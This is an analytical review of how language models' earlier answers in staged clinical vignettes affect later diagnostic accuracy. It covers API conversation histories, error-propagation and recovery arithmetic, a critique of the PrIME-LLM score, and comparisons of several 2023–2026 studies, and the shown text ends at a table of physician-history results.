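# Multi-turn clinical questioning by language models: how earlier answers affect later diagnostic stages

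## What does a model carry from one diagnostic stage to the next?

A large language model is a computer program that writes a reply by continuing the text it receives. Researchers test these models on vignettes, which are written patient cases like those medical students learn from. Some tests ask the model one question per case. Others split the case into stages, roughly as a consultation does. The model first lists the conditions that could explain the patient's findings (the differential diagnosis), then chooses medical tests, names a final diagnosis, and proposes treatment. Each stage has its own question and often adds new information.

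When a model works through a case in stages instead of answering a single question, the text it reads before naming a final diagnosis includes its own earlier answers, some of which may be wrong. An early mistake might make later answers worse, or it might do no harm if the test results are clear enough. Studies disagree on which happens and how often.

### How earlier answers get back into the model

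The model keeps no memory between one question and the next. Developers reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their program send text to the company's servers and receive a reply. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, describes this interface as stateless by default, meaning that the program has to send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request to its models as independent of the others. The model can therefore use information from stage one when it answers stage three only if software has included that information in the new request.

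A request is a list of messages, each with a role. The system message holds standing instructions, user messages hold the questions, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. A turn is one message to the model and the model's reply. In an invented case where each stage takes one turn, a 58-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms. The cause is an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery.

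| Stage | What the software adds to the list | What the model answers, and the software resends from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Differential diagnosis | Symptoms, examination findings, a question about possible causes | Heart attack, angina, inflammation around the heart. **Wrong: aortic dissection is missing** |
| 2. Testing | A question about which tests to order | Heart tracing and a blood test for heart-muscle damage. Incomplete: no scan of the aorta |
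| 3. Final diagnosis | Results: normal tracing, normal blood test, and a CT scan showing a tear in the aorta close to the heart | Either aortic dissection, or heart attack again |
| 4. Management | A question about treatment | Either emergency surgery, or blood thinners that could kill this patient |

The fourth request holds eight messages: the system message, four questions and three replies. The third message is the faulty list of causes, exactly as the model first wrote it, with nothing to mark it as faulty. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) built their API requests this way in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston.

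The "assistant" label on a message doesn't guarantee that the model wrote it. OpenAI's technical reference describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", and Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore delete the faulty list from the chest-pain case, or replace it with a cardiologist's list under the same label, and ask the stage-three question again. Nearly every experiment on this subject depends on being able to edit earlier messages in this way.

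Both companies can now also store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer's program sends only new text. The model still processes the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills for it as input. It matters more whether the model gets back the reasoning that many current models write before the visible answer. Anthropic asks developers to return each reply unchanged, including any reasoning blocks, and OpenAI has a setting that lets some models reuse reasoning from earlier turns. Two experiments can both report that they "preserved context" even if one returned only the model's list of diagnoses and the other also returned the reasoning behind it.

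### Four ways to present the same case

The history is the set of earlier questions and answers in the model's input. (The patient's own past is the medical history, a different thing.) Experiments compare four conditions:

- No history: each stage's question goes out in a fresh conversation, with the patient's findings up to that point but none of the earlier questions and answers.
- Own-answer history: the model's own earlier answers stay in, right or wrong, as in the table above.
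- Reference-answer history: the experimenter replaces the model's earlier answers with a clinician's or with those of the answer key.
- Single-prompt presentation: the model gets the whole case at once, with no earlier turns.

In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) used 36 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each time they asked a new question, they supplied the reference answers to all the preceding ones. A model that had given a wrong differential diagnosis would therefore have seen a correct one before it chose tests. The methods section also mentions one continuous session per case, so it is unclear whether the model's own replies stayed in the conversation alongside the reference answers.

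None of the possible comparisons isolates the effect of the model's earlier mistakes. If a model does better with reference answers than with its own, part of the gain comes from removing its mistakes, but part may come from hints in the reference answers. For example, a reference differential that includes aortic dissection gives the model a diagnosis it had missed. The gap can therefore overstate the harm the mistakes did. Removing the conversation history avoids the hints, but it also removes the model's correct answers and shortens the input. Presenting the whole case in a single prompt changes even more, since the model sees the CT result before it has answered any questions.

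### Anchoring and premature closure

Doctors had names for this kind of error long before language models. Anchoring means giving an early impression too much weight when weighing new evidence. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis and ending the investigation before there is enough evidence. The two often occur together, but a doctor can also anchor while continuing to order tests, by underrating what they show. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care, illustrates anchoring with a clinician who makes the same mistake as in the table, taking an aortic dissection for a heart attack, and then cannot use the conflicting findings to correct the diagnosis.

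For doctors, the patient's chart is something like a re-sent history. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man with headache and trouble finding words. After a brain biopsy, his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Over the follow-up visits, they came to treat this diagnosis as certain and recorded it that way in the chart. They continued the treatment even though repeated scans showed the lesions growing. Four months after his first admission he came back much worse, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. A model's earlier answer can likewise lose its original uncertainty if it is re-sent as a bare list of conditions.

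Experimental evidence suggests that early misleading information contributes to diagnostic error. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 vignettes each, with a distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or not at all. One case of liver cirrhosis, for example, mentioned an old operation for prostate cancer, and judges attributed the answer "recurrent prostate cancer" to that distraction. Mean accuracy was 0.27 without a distracting finding, 0.17 with one at the end and 0.11 with one at the beginning, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students who met the distraction early also spent less time per word on the case (0.44 seconds against 0.49), which is consistent with premature closure. The instruction to work fast and the statement that "the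 first impression is often correct" probably enlarged the effect.

Confirmation bias, in which people look mainly for evidence that supports what they already suspect, could also explain faster reading. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that an experiment cannot separate anchoring from confirmation bias unless someone records what the doctor suspected before the misleading cue appeared. A staged test of a language model produces such a record, because the model gives its stage-one differential before it receives the test results. But the record cannot reveal a mental process, so "anchoring" in a model can only describe a pattern in which the first diagnosis persists in its answers after evidence against it has arrived.

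### A simple model of compounding

Error propagation here means that an early wrong answer causes a model to get a later question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Recovery means that the model answers correctly at a later stage after a wrong answer earlier in the same case.

Let p(t) be the share of cases that the model gets right at stage t. Let a be its accuracy at the next stage after a right answer, and b its accuracy after a wrong one. A right answer at stage t + 1 can follow either kind, so

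p(t+1) = a·p(t) + b·(1 − p(t)).

If a and b stay the same from stage to stage, accuracy moves towards a fixed level. That level is b/(1 − a + b), found by setting p(t+1) equal to p(t). The gap between accuracy and that level is multiplied by a − b at each stage.

Suppose a model has a first-stage accuracy of 0.70 and a = 0.9. Out of 100 cases, it gets 70 right at the first stage and 7 of those wrong at the second. If b = 0.6, it also corrects 18 of the 30 cases it first got wrong and ends with 81 right. If b = 0.2, it corrects only 6 and ends with 69 right.

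| Accuracy after a wrong answer (b) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0 (no recovery) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0 |

The model is equally reliable after a right answer in all three rows, so only its recovery after a wrong answer determines whether accuracy rises or falls across stages. The break-even value of b is about 0.23. In every row, the model is more likely to answer wrongly after a wrong answer than after a right one, yet accuracy rises in the first row. Accuracy can therefore rise across stages even when errors propagate.

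A model can be more accurate after a correct answer (a) than after a wrong one (b) even if its earlier answers don't affect its later ones. Suppose half the cases are easy, with 0.9 accuracy at every stage, and half are hard, with 0.5, and earlier answers have no influence. Pooling the cases gives a ≈ 0.76 and b ≈ 0.57, only because wrong answers come mostly from the hard half. To show that earlier answers affect later ones, an experimenter has to change the conversation history and keep the case the same.

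Measurements outside medicine give some idea of realistic values. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models reasoning step by step lost track of a changing situation 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after an error. Errors were nearly three times as likely after an error, but the next step was still right 91% of the time, and with these values the formula settles at about 0.97. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a refined version of the same arithmetic for models that operate software, with separate recovery rates for errors that the software catches and errors that run silently. With only one kind of error, its equation takes the form above. A missed dissection is a silent error, because an incomplete list of diagnoses doesn't trigger an error message.

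Recovery also requires the model to act on contrary evidence when it appears. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several models work together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often such systems recover.

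### Why multiplying the stages misleads

If a model is 90% accurate at each of four stages, multiplying the accuracies gives a 66% chance that all four answers are right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind this common calculation: accuracy is constant, each step is independent of the others, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the whole task fail. Even under these assumptions, the result does not mean that a third of patients end up with the wrong treatment, because accuracy at the last stage is still 90%.

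The shortcut is even less accurate when new evidence arrives between stages. An early slip in a long sum stays in the total because no later number exposes it, but in the chest-pain case the CT scan can overturn the first list of diagnoses. Chai and Zomorrodi supplied test results before they asked for the final diagnosis, and ChatGPT-4o's best scores were 71.0% on the differential, 39.4% on the choice of tests and 98.4% on the final diagnosis. Multiplying the first two scores would have predicted about 28% for the third. Because the history contained the key's answers, these figures cannot measure recovery from earlier errors, but they do show how much the difficulty of the question changes between stages. For the same reason, a realistic version of the formula needs new values of a and b at every stage.

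Scripted vignettes supply that evidence whether or not the model asks for it. In the invented case, the CT result arrives although the model never ordered a scan, whereas in a hospital someone has to order the test. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for a blood clot in the lung in 8.8% of visits, compared with 13.4% when it didn't, and those tests came about 15 minutes later. Clots were found at about the same rate in both groups within 30 days, so the mention of heart failure apparently delayed diagnoses without reflecting a lower risk. The study is observational, and patients may have influenced their doctors in ways the records don't show. But if an early idea can prevent the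 decisive test, recovery rates from scripted vignettes probably overstate how often a model would recover when its own choices determine which results it receives.

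## How accurate are models at each stage when they keep their own earlier answers?

Researchers at Mass General Brigham have twice tested how accurate models are at each stage when they keep their earlier answers, using scripted cases from the MSD Manual. In January 2023 they ran all 36 cases then online through ChatGPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the time. They kept each case in a single chat session so that ChatGPT's earlier answers remained in the conversation, and three people ran every case separately. ChatGPT got 60.3% of the decisions right on the differential diagnosis, 76.9% on the final diagnosis and 71.7% across all questions. Rao and colleagues published the second test, which covered 21 models from five companies, in April 2026. Accuracy was again lowest on the differential diagnosis and highest on the final diagnosis.

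### The 2026 study

The study uses 29 of the MSD vignettes, each with questions at all four stages and some miscellaneous ones. The questions are "select all that apply", so most have several correct options. Rao and colleagues ran each case three times per model, starting afresh each time, and collected 16,254 responses. That is 258 responses per run through the 29 cases, or about nine per case.

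Most models received the full conversation history with each request, but three OpenAI models ran through the ChatGPT website, which keeps the history automatically. The researchers switched off web search and left optional reasoning modes off. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key, one student per response. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier.

A regression over all the questions gives the average differences between question types, with the choice of tests as the baseline:

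| Question type | Accuracy compared with choosing tests |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 8 points lower |
| Final diagnosis | 13 points higher |
| Management | 5 points higher |
| Miscellaneous | 8 points higher |

Accuracy rises by about 21 points between the first stage and the final diagnosis, then falls by 8 at management. In 2023, the gap between differential and final diagnosis was about 17 points. The two studies used different marking and different sets of cases, so the difference between 17 and 21 means little, but the gap evidently did not close over three years of model improvements.

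### Partial credit and full credit

Average accuracy over all questions ranged from 0.81 for the weakest model to 0.90 for the strongest. The same paper reports that models failed the differential diagnosis questions at rates "often exceeding 0.80". Both figures describe the same answers, but accuracy gives partial credit, while the failure rate counts a question as failed unless the model included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

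The second rule is hard to meet when a question has many options. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score with partial credit is 85%, but it gets all ten right on only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of such questions.

Mass General Brigham's press summary, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that the models reach the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time and fail the differential more than 80% of the time. This comparison mixes the two scoring rules, since the first figure appears to include partial credit and the second does not. A commentary on physician Peter Attia's website reports roughly 75% accuracy on the differential with partial credit, and a failure rate below 40% on the final diagnosis without it.

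| Stage | With partial credit | Full credit only |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | About 75% | Usually under 20% |
| Final diagnosis | Over 90% | Over 60% |

Models are much more accurate at final diagnosis than at the other stages under either rule. But an accuracy of over 60% gives much less reason to rely on the answer than one of over 90%.

A differential that fails can still be fairly good. In the earlier chest-pain case, a list that includes aortic dissection and every other condition on the key fails if it also includes one that the key excludes, and a list without dissection gets the same score. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how often the models missed the patient's actual disease, which is the mistake most likely to cause errors at later stages.

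For the same reason, the failure rates are weak evidence of premature closure. Rao and colleagues write that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where doctors keep several possibilities open, and the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) repeats this as a finding of the study. Premature closure should produce lists that are too short, but a failure rate also counts lists that are too long. The researchers would have to report omissions and false inclusions separately to distinguish the two.

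### What the PrIME-LLM score measures

Rao and colleagues also combine each model's results into one number, the PrIME-LLM score (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs). They plot the model's accuracy on each of the five question types on a radar chart with five equally spaced axes, then join the points to form a pentagon. The score is the pentagon's area divided by the area a perfect model would get.

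Neighboring axes are 72 degrees apart. If a model's accuracies on two neighbors are r₁ and r₂, the triangle between them has the area ½ · r₁ · r₂ · sin 72°. Five such triangles make up the pentagon, and for a perfect model every product of accuracies is 1. The factor ½ · sin 72° cancels in the division, which leaves

PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

A model with an accuracy of 0.88 on all five question types scores 0.88², or 0.77. A reader who takes this score for the percentage of correct answers would underestimate the model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

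The published PrIME-LLM scores range from 0.64 to 0.78, with Grok 4 highest. Gemini 1.5 Flash is lowest in the abstract, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is lowest in the results section. Squaring the overall accuracies, which range from 0.81 to 0.90, gives a similar range of 0.66 to 0.81. The two ranges need not match exactly, because overall accuracy averages over questions, while PrIME-LLM gives the five question types equal weight.

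Squaring stretches any gap near 0.85 by a factor of about 1.7, including gaps caused by random variation between runs. The wider spread of PrIME-LLM scores therefore does not by itself show, as the paper suggests, that they reveal differences which plain accuracy hides. In the study's regressions, models built for reasoning were 4 points more accurate per question and 7 points higher on PrIME-LLM, close to the 6.8 points that squaring alone would produce (4 × 1.7). The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

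The score's other purpose is to reward balance, so that a model can't hide a weak stage behind strong ones. Whether it does so depends on where the weak stages sit on the chart. Let m be a model's mean accuracy over the five types and d₁ to d₅ the amounts by which each type lies above or below it. The formula then becomes

PrIME-LLM = m² + (d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₄ + d₄d₅ + d₅d₁) / 5.

The second term lowers the score when weak types sit next to strong ones. When two weak types are neighbors, their product is positive, and the term can raise the score instead. Three invented models with the same mean accuracy show the difference:

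| Accuracies in order around the chart | Mean | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74, 0.74, 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.548 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.554 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.522 |

The second model is badly unbalanced but still beats the balanced one. The third has the same five accuracies as the second in a different order. Sensitivity to order is a known weakness of radar charts. Dorador (2025) points out in *Optimizing Feature Ordering in Radar Charts for Multi-Profile Comparison* that the features usually have no natural circular order, so an arbitrary choice of order affects what the reader sees.

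Rao and colleagues list the two weakest question types, differential diagnosis and testing, next to each other. A model with plausible accuracies of 0.75, 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, in that order, gets a combined score of 0.740, the same as a model with 0.86 on every type. For models like these, uneven accuracy doesn't lower the combined score, and plain accuracy for each stage is more informative.

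### Why a poor start need not spoil the final diagnosis

Suppose each case had one differential question and one final-diagnosis question, and a model failed 80% of the first and 40% of the second. Out of 100 cases, 60 would end with the right diagnosis, and at most 20 of those could have begun with a perfect differential. So in at least 40 of the 80 cases with a flawed differential, the model would still reach the right diagnosis, even with its own flawed answer in the history.

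That would be a recovery rate of at least one half, though "recovery" is a loose term here because some of the flawed lists would have contained the right disease all along. Much of the recovery is also due to the scripted vignettes, which provide the right results after every stage whatever the model ordered, as with the CT scan in the chest-pain case. Mass General Brigham acknowledges in its summary that the models received more information so that they could go on to the next stage even after failing the differential.

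High accuracy on the final diagnosis therefore shows that a model can usually diagnose correctly from a complete file, even one containing its own earlier mistakes, but not that it could have assembled that file. Prior exposure to the cases may also raise accuracy. The cases are public, and Susana Manso García, a family doctor who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), notes that they may have been in the models' training data.

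The study also can't show how much harm the earlier mistakes did, because every model saw its own history in every run. A model that got 92% of final diagnoses right might have got 97% or 88% without its earlier answers. Measuring the effect would require experiments that swap the history.

### The same cases with the answer key in the history

Chai and Zomorrodi, who put the answer key's answers in the history, tested three models on the MSD cases. The Mass General Brigham study also tested two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives each model's better result from two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The setting made no statistically significant difference.

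| Stage | Cases | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 36 | 71.0% | 61.9% | 71.6% |
| Essential immediate steps | 12 | 72.0% | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| Testing | 21 | 39.4% | 48.1% | 50.8% |
| Final diagnosis | 33 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Treatment | 32 | 81.3% | 73.6% | 82.0% |

Accuracy follows a similar pattern, with the lowest scores in the early stages, almost perfect scores on the final diagnosis, and scores in between on treatment. Chai and Zomorrodi attribute the high accuracy on the final diagnosis to the amount of information the models had by then. That question also listed possible diagnoses, so a model that had never thought of the right disease would see it among the options.

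The testing score is the share of the key's tests that the model chose, with no deduction for unnecessary ones. The models scored 39% to 51%, so they left out roughly half of the recommended tests or more. A wrong differential diagnosis can't explain these omissions, because the models had a correct one to work from.

The same is true of the weakest stage in the study by Rao and colleagues, the differential. It comes at the start of the diagnostic sequence, before the model has given any diagnosis that could mislead it. In both studies, then, models score lowest where their own earlier mistakes can have little or no effect. Choosing what to consider and what to test is apparently hard for these models even without earlier mistakes.

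Final-diagnosis scores were over 90% in the study where models kept their own earlier answers and about 97% in the study where they were given the answer key's, but the models' mistakes may not explain the difference. The studies used different marking rules, models and numbers of cases, and the answer key gives hints as well as removing errors. Any of these could account for a few points.

### Accuracy as information arrives

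In the MSD cases, both the question and the available information change between stages, so part of the rise in accuracy from differential to final diagnosis may come from an easier question. A cleaner test is to ask for the diagnosis at every stage and change only the patient information given to the model.

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, come close to testing this and keep the model's own answer in the conversation. They gave four Chinese models 56 published cases. Half were chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half were relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage and can affect several organs. Each model first listed three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, then received further results and gave a final diagnosis. They told it to base the final diagnosis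 on both its own list and the results, so the earlier answer could easily influence the final one.

For COPD there was little left to gain. Between 23 and 25 of the 28 cases already had the right diagnosis in first place, and 23 to 26 had it at the end. One model, Leftdoctor GPT, went from 25 to 23, so at least two correct diagnoses turned into wrong ones after the extra results came in. The rare disease gave the models much more to correct:

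| Model | Right disease among first three | Right final diagnosis | Fewest possible recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 8 of 16 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 12 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 16 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2 of 23 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 4 of 28 | 8 of 28 | 4 of 24 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. DeepSeek missed the disease in 16 cases at first. Even if it kept all 12 of its early successes, 8 of its 20 correct final diagnoses must have come from those 16 cases. If it lost any of the 12, more than 8 did.

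Here "wrong at first" means that the right disease was missing from the list, so a correct final diagnosis is a full recovery. Two models recovered in at least half of the cases they had missed. The other two ended with the wrong diagnosis in 21 and 20 of the 28 cases. Wang, Yang and Guo did not run the final question without the list, so we can't tell whether these models' own lists caused the errors or the models couldn't recognize the disease anyway. When the researchers sorted the errors behind the wrong final diagnoses of the rare disease, the most common kind, 21 of 61, was neglect of negative evidence, meaning findings that should have ruled something out. A model could make this error because it sticks to an early answer or because it reads negative results badly under any conditions.

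Accuracy also rises where researchers do not report keeping the model's earlier answers. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) gave models 104 complex cases in three versions, each with more test results than the last. The best model at each stage got 42%, 56% and 83% of the main diagnoses right. Models can improve this much without having worked through the earlier stages.

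Doctors also become more accurate as a case progresses. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases at triage on arrival, 69.6% after the emergency doctor's examination, and 79.7% at admission to a ward or intensive care. Over the same stages, one physician went from 54.4% to 60.8% to 75.9%, and the other from 48.1% to 50.6% to 68.4%. The model's average lead over the two physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This seems to conflict with the idea that language models are especially bad at the early part of a case, although naming a likely diagnosis is a different task from selecting every condition that cannot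 yet be ruled out.

### When the model has to ask for the results

All of these studies give the model information without it having to ask. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) instead had 32 models request findings one at a time in 20 difficult blood-cancer cases that the team wrote. Any result a model doesn't request stays hidden. Each case has three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the detailed genetic work-up, and the model has to commit to a diagnosis and a treatment plan in each. Its earlier requests and diagnoses stay in the conversation.

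Here the share of fully correct diagnoses fell, from 48.7% in the first round to 41.6% in the third. The study follows individual cases, so the recovery arithmetic from earlier applies directly. Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 151 were still correct in the third, which makes a about 0.49. Of 323 that were wrong or only partly right, 111 became correct, which makes b about 0.34. (The paper describes wrong diagnoses as persisting at nearly twice the rate at which correct ones survived. Its own counts give 66% against 49%.)

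Part of the explanation is that the models asked for less information in the third round, when the genetic results became available. They obtained 26% of the available findings in that round, compared with 57% in each of the first two. Models that gathered more information also tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.69), though better models may simply do both well.

The standard for a fully correct answer also rose from round to round, which makes the fall in accuracy look worse than it is. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%, while partly correct ones rose from 34.3% to 46.8%. In one case, the models correctly identified a bone-marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukemia in the third, but lost full credit because they did not give the exact subtype and risk group. As a result, 26 of the 29 initially correct answers to that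 case count as having deteriorated, even though those models revised their diagnosis as the disease progressed instead of anchoring on their first answer.

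## Is a wrong answer more likely to be followed by another, and is the history the cause?

Language models answering medical questions make more mistakes right after a wrong answer than after a correct one. Two studies from 2026 found this in all 29 models they tested. But, as with the easy and hard cases earlier, differences in difficulty alone could produce this pattern. One of the studies also replaced the models' earlier answers with physicians' answers. This should have helped if the models' own mistakes were causing later ones, but three of the five models in that study did worse.

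### Follow-up questions from real patients

*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients ask questions of health professionals whose credentials the moderators have verified. It includes only threads in which the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a professional answered every one. There are 2,437 such threads from 2015 to 2023, and the paper tests five models on 238 of them, which contain 948 questions. A patient in these threads might ask what a blood result means, then whether to stop a medicine, then say thank you, so the turns are not diagnostic stages.

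Each model answered the patient's first message and then each of the patient's real follow-ups in turn, with its own earlier answers in the history. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the physician's. An answer got 1 point if its explanation, next steps, warnings and urgency all matched, and half a point if it was useful but had one gap, such as a missing warning. It got 0 if it missed the question, contained a harmful error or badly misjudged the urgency. The table gives average scores out of 100.

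| Model | First turn | Second | Third | Fourth to sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

Every model's score fell between the first and third turns, by 16.2 points for GPT-5 and 25.0 for Claude Haiku, and the share of wrong answers roughly tripled. Scores leveled off after the third turn, but the sample had changed by then, since only 109 of the 238 threads had a fourth turn.

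A falling average score is weak evidence that one mistake leads to another, because scores would also fall if later questions were harder than the first ones. Checking this directly requires following each conversation from one answer to the next.

### The error propagation rate

Munnangi and Savage define the error propagation rate as the probability that a model's next answer is wrong given that its current answer is wrong:

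EPR = P(next answer scores 0 | current answer scores 0).

This probability is 1 − b in the earlier compounding formula, if half-right answers count as right. They divide it by the probability of a wrong answer after a fully correct one and call the result the amplification factor.

| Model | Wrong after a wrong answer (EPR) | Wrong after a fully correct answer | Amplification factor | Wrong overall |
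|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 6.3% | 6.1 | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 15.6% | 2.6 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 8.3% | 4.2 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 13.3% | 3.3 | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.9 | 21.7% |

The rate only measures how often one mistake follows another, whether or not the first caused the second, so its name is misleading.

The five models' rates in the first column are similar, ranging from 35% to 44%, and the confidence interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 27% to 50%. The amplification factors differ mainly because the models differ in how often they err after a correct answer. GPT-5 has the highest factor because it rarely errs after a correct answer, so its high factor is a poor reason to consider it the model most prone to cascading errors.

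The factor also leaves out half-right answers, which make up 47.5% of GPT-5's answers and 72.0% of Llama's. Only 6.2% of Llama's answers were fully correct, so its baseline of 22.0% is based on fewer than 60 answers. For GPT-5, we can use the overall error rate to estimate a rough baseline that includes half-right answers. If the overall rate is steady at 11.3% and the rate after a wrong answer is 38.6%, the rate after all other answers is (0.113 − 0.113 × 0.386) / 0.887, or about 8%. This lowers the factor from 6.1 to about 5.

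After a wrong answer, these models gave a next answer that was at least half right 56% to 65% of the time. By contrast, in *ASCENT* (2026), a test with true diagnostic steps, the model o3-mini recovered from none of its 275 wrong impressions.

### Hard conversations produce the same pattern

Suppose a model answers questions in 1,000 threads, of which 200 are hard and 800 are easy. Each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong in a hard thread and a 5% chance in an easy one, and no answer affects the next.

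| | 200 hard threads | 800 easy threads | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| First answer wrong, next also wrong | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| First answer not wrong | 120 | 760 | 880 |
| First answer not wrong, next wrong | 48 | 38 | 86 |

After a wrong answer, the next answer is also wrong in 34 of 120 cases, an error propagation rate of 28%. After an answer that was not wrong, the next is wrong in 86 of 880 cases, or 10%. The rate is nearly three times as high after a mistake only because two thirds of the wrong first answers come from the fifth of threads that are hard.

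Slightly different numbers almost exactly reproduce GPT-5's results above. If 12% of threads are hard, and the model gets 60% of answers wrong in those and 5% wrong in the rest, it is wrong 12% of the time overall, 39% after a wrong answer and 8% after any other answer.

There is a general formula for this. Let w be the probability of a wrong answer in a given thread, and μ its average over all threads. If answers within a thread are independent, then

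P(wrong | previous wrong) − P(wrong | previous not wrong) = Var(w) / (μ(1 − μ)).

In the example of 1,000 threads, the variance of w is 0.0196 and μ is 0.12, which gives a gap of 18.6 percentage points between the unrounded rates. Any variation in difficulty between threads therefore creates a gap, which grows as the variation increases.

Economists faced the same problem with employment records. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because some people were always more at risk. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first "true state dependence" and the second spurious, and illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. In one version, each person's urn has a different mix, and each ball is put back after it is drawn. A red ball then predicts another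 because it suggests that the urn is mostly red. In another version, everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn. Only the second version corresponds to error propagation, and counting how often red follows red isn't enough to tell which version produced the draws.

An earlier outcome can affect a later one even when differences between people also explain part of the pattern. In Heckman's data on married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment still affected later employment after he allowed for differences between the women, but methods that handled those differences poorly greatly overstated the effect.

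Correcting for each thread's average difficulty isn't enough either. Heckman also describes urns whose contents change at random between draws, regardless of the color drawn, so that neighboring draws resemble each other more than distant ones. Medical threads are probably similar, since two consecutive questions may concern the same obscure drug before the patient moves on to something easier. Difficulty does vary within threads, since 16.8% of GPT-5's conversations and 27.7% of Claude Haiku's contain both a fully correct answer and a completely wrong one.

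The results also give direct evidence that some questions are harder for every model. On 47.4% of the 948 questions, none of the five models gave a fully correct answer. If the models had failed independently, the expected share would be only 28%, the product of their individual failure rates. Something about those questions, or about the physicians' answers used as the key, made them difficult for all five models.

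### Putting physicians' answers in the history

A model's history is text, so an experimenter can edit it and test the same model with a different past, which Heckman could not do with people. Munnangi and Savage reran the 710 follow-up questions with all the models' earlier answers replaced by the physicians' real ones (a reference-answer history). If the models' own mistakes had been causing the decline, scores should have recovered.

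| Model | Third-turn score, own answers | Third-turn score, physicians' answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 45.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6 | 45.6 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1 | 35.7 | −4.4 |

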